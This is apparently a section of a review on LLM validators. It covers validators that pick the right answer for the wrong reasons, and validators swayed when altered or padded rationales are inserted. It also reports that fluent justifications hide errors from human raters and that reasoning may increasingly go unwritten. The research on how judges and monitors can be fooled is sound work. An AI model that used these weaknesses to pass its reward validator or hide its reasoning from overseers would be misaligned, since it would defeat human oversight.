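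In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a validator chooses the better answer but misses what is wrong with the other one. They built 2,092 pairs of answers on subjects such as medicine and law, and planted one error in the worse answer of each pair. The error was an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Seven models wrote a rationale of two to four sentences and then named the better answer.

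The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether rationales from correct verdicts, 100 per model, identified the planted error. It rejected 78 of the 700. A human reviewer agreed with 68 of those rejections and with all 42 of the acceptances they reviewed, though seeing Claude's decisions may have raised the agreement. Six of the ten disagreements concerned missing qualifications, where the faulty answer contains no false statement for a rationale to identify. About one in ten correct verdicts therefore came with reasons that missed the error.

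On a harder subset, the share of right verdicts with a supporting rationale ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The confidence intervals suggest that these figures rest on about a dozen rationales per model or fewer, so they are too uncertain for ranking the models. Li and colleagues also combine the two measures:

P(right verdict and supporting reasons) = P(right verdict) × P(supporting reasons | right verdict).

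For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives 0.897 × 0.857, or 77%. GPT-4o mini was seldom right on this subset, so its result is 20%, even though three quarters of its right verdicts had supporting reasons.

A rationale can miss the error and still be faithful, if the validator chose the better answer because it was more detailed and accurately gave that as its reason. But the same criterion could pick the wrong answer on other items. This may be why the experiments on training found that right verdicts with wrong reasons help predict how poorly a validator will work as a source of rewards. Even when a rationale names the error, the error may not have decided the verdict, because the validator could have found it while looking for arguments for a choice it had already made.

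### Validators that read another model's reasons

Many systems pass a model's reasoning to the validator along with its answer. Researchers can easily alter that reasoning, and doing so has large effects on the verdict.

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) used a DeepSeek model's answers and rationales for 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A second call to the model received the passages, the answer and some version of the rationale, and judged whether the evidence supported the answer. The table shows how often this verdict differed from the one given with the original rationale, as a range over three sets of questions.

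| Change to the rationale | Prompt asks the validator to check the rationale | Prompt asks only whether the answer is supported |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1–4% | 0–2.5% |
| A key name, date or relation replaced | 34–55% | 10–17.5% |
| Rationale now implies another answer | 35–51% | 14–22% |

Repeating the original condition changed only 1.5% of verdicts, so the effect of false statements is far larger than chance variation. The effect varied between models. On one set of 100 questions, false statements changed 75% to 77% of verdicts by a Qwen model, 28% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2% to 8% by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The reasoning model may have judged support directly from the passages and largely ignored the rationale.

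An accurate rationale brought little benefit. On MuSiQue, the largest of the three sets, the validator accepted 86.5% of answers without a rationale and 85.5% with the original rationale. But its verdicts with and without the rationale differed on 14% of questions, compared with 3% between two identical runs.

People checked 48 of the altered rationales and found that 42 were validly corrupted. In 13 of these 42 cases, the validator rejected support for an answer that was still correct. In 16, it continued to mark the output as supported. In the other 13, the answer had also become wrong or rejection was appropriate.

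Zhang and Wu call the 16 cases "corruption overtrust", but whether they are errors depends on the validator's task. The validator should have rejected them if it had to judge the reasoning along with the answer, but if it had to judge only the answer, it was right to disregard a bad rationale for a good answer. A person who judged ten such outputs without seeing the model's verdict rejected or found unclear nine of the ten, but this person was also judging the answer together with the rationale shown.

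Asking separate questions removes much of this ambiguity. On 100 questions, Zhang and Wu had the validator judge the answer, the rationale and the whole output separately. When the rationale contained a false name or date, the validator still found 90% of the answers supported, but it accepted only 12% of the rationales and 12% of the whole outputs. A single verdict had evidently mixed judgements of the answer and the rationale. Such errors also occur in unaltered rationales, 11 of 100 in this case.

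*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tested validators that had no reference passages and gave direct verdicts. Weak validators tended to accept whatever reasoning they were shown. On factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept a wrong answer it had previously rejected in 34.0% of all cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in 0.6% of cases, while in 16.6% the reasoning led it to reject a wrong answer it had previously accepted. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

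Strong validators could also become too strict. On questions that required combining facts, Claude's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% when it saw the reasoning, and the share of cases in which it rejected a correct answer rose from 6.0% to 21.8%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every validator accepted more answers, including wrong ones.

The researchers then added four sentences of general knowledge, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table gives the share of answers that each validator passed.

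| Validator | Original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* concludes that both fluency and factual accuracy affect validators. The evidence is stronger for fluency, or at least for relevance. True but irrelevant sentences made DeepSeek-V3.1 reject nearly every answer, including almost all the correct ones. Making the sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate further but slightly raised GPT-4o's. A validator that reacts this way is responding to how the reasoning looks, although its task is to judge the answer.

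### Can people use the reasons to check a verdict?

Reasons can improve a verdict without fully explaining what caused it. Writing down the subtotals for Benjamin's books can help a validator even if it also has a position bias that it never mentions. Cue tests can reveal the bias, but they don't show that the arithmetic was useless. Reasons may be leaving out more over time, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

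A second defence of written reasons is that people can audit them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested a similar claim, that justifications help people check answers. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, either alone or with a justification written by a model. The students correctly judged whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Each figure is based on about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

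Language models gained much more from the same justifications, which raised the average accuracy of three models' direct verdicts from 55.0% to 84.8%. This gain looks larger than it would on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose the 40 problems so that about half of the direct verdicts would be wrong. Letting the models think briefly without a justification raised their accuracy about as much, to 85.0%, and combining the two raised it to 90.8%.

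To measure whether justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, Zhu and colleagues divide the items into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. Their score, balanced verifiability, is

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP),

where each term is the rater's accuracy with the justification in one group. FP, for example, stands for wrong answers that the rater had accepted without it. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however many of the answers are right.

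By this measure, more capable models did not write more useful justifications. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Preference training also made wrong answers harder to catch in one small model, Tulu3.1-8B. On grade-school mathematics, raters caught 71.7% of the wrong answers in the FP group before this training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the justifications more fluent and so removed signs of error.

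Rewriting the justifications in another style or adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help, but two methods that brought in new information did. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, it added the results of an outside fact-check.

These justifications supported answers rather than verdicts, so the study tests auditing only indirectly. A validator's reasons may be easier to check when they point to something specific. In Farrag's study of code review, for instance, the explanations of correct rejections nearly always identified the planted bug, and a programmer can confirm a bug by running the code. A reader has no comparable way to test a general statement that one essay is clearer than another.
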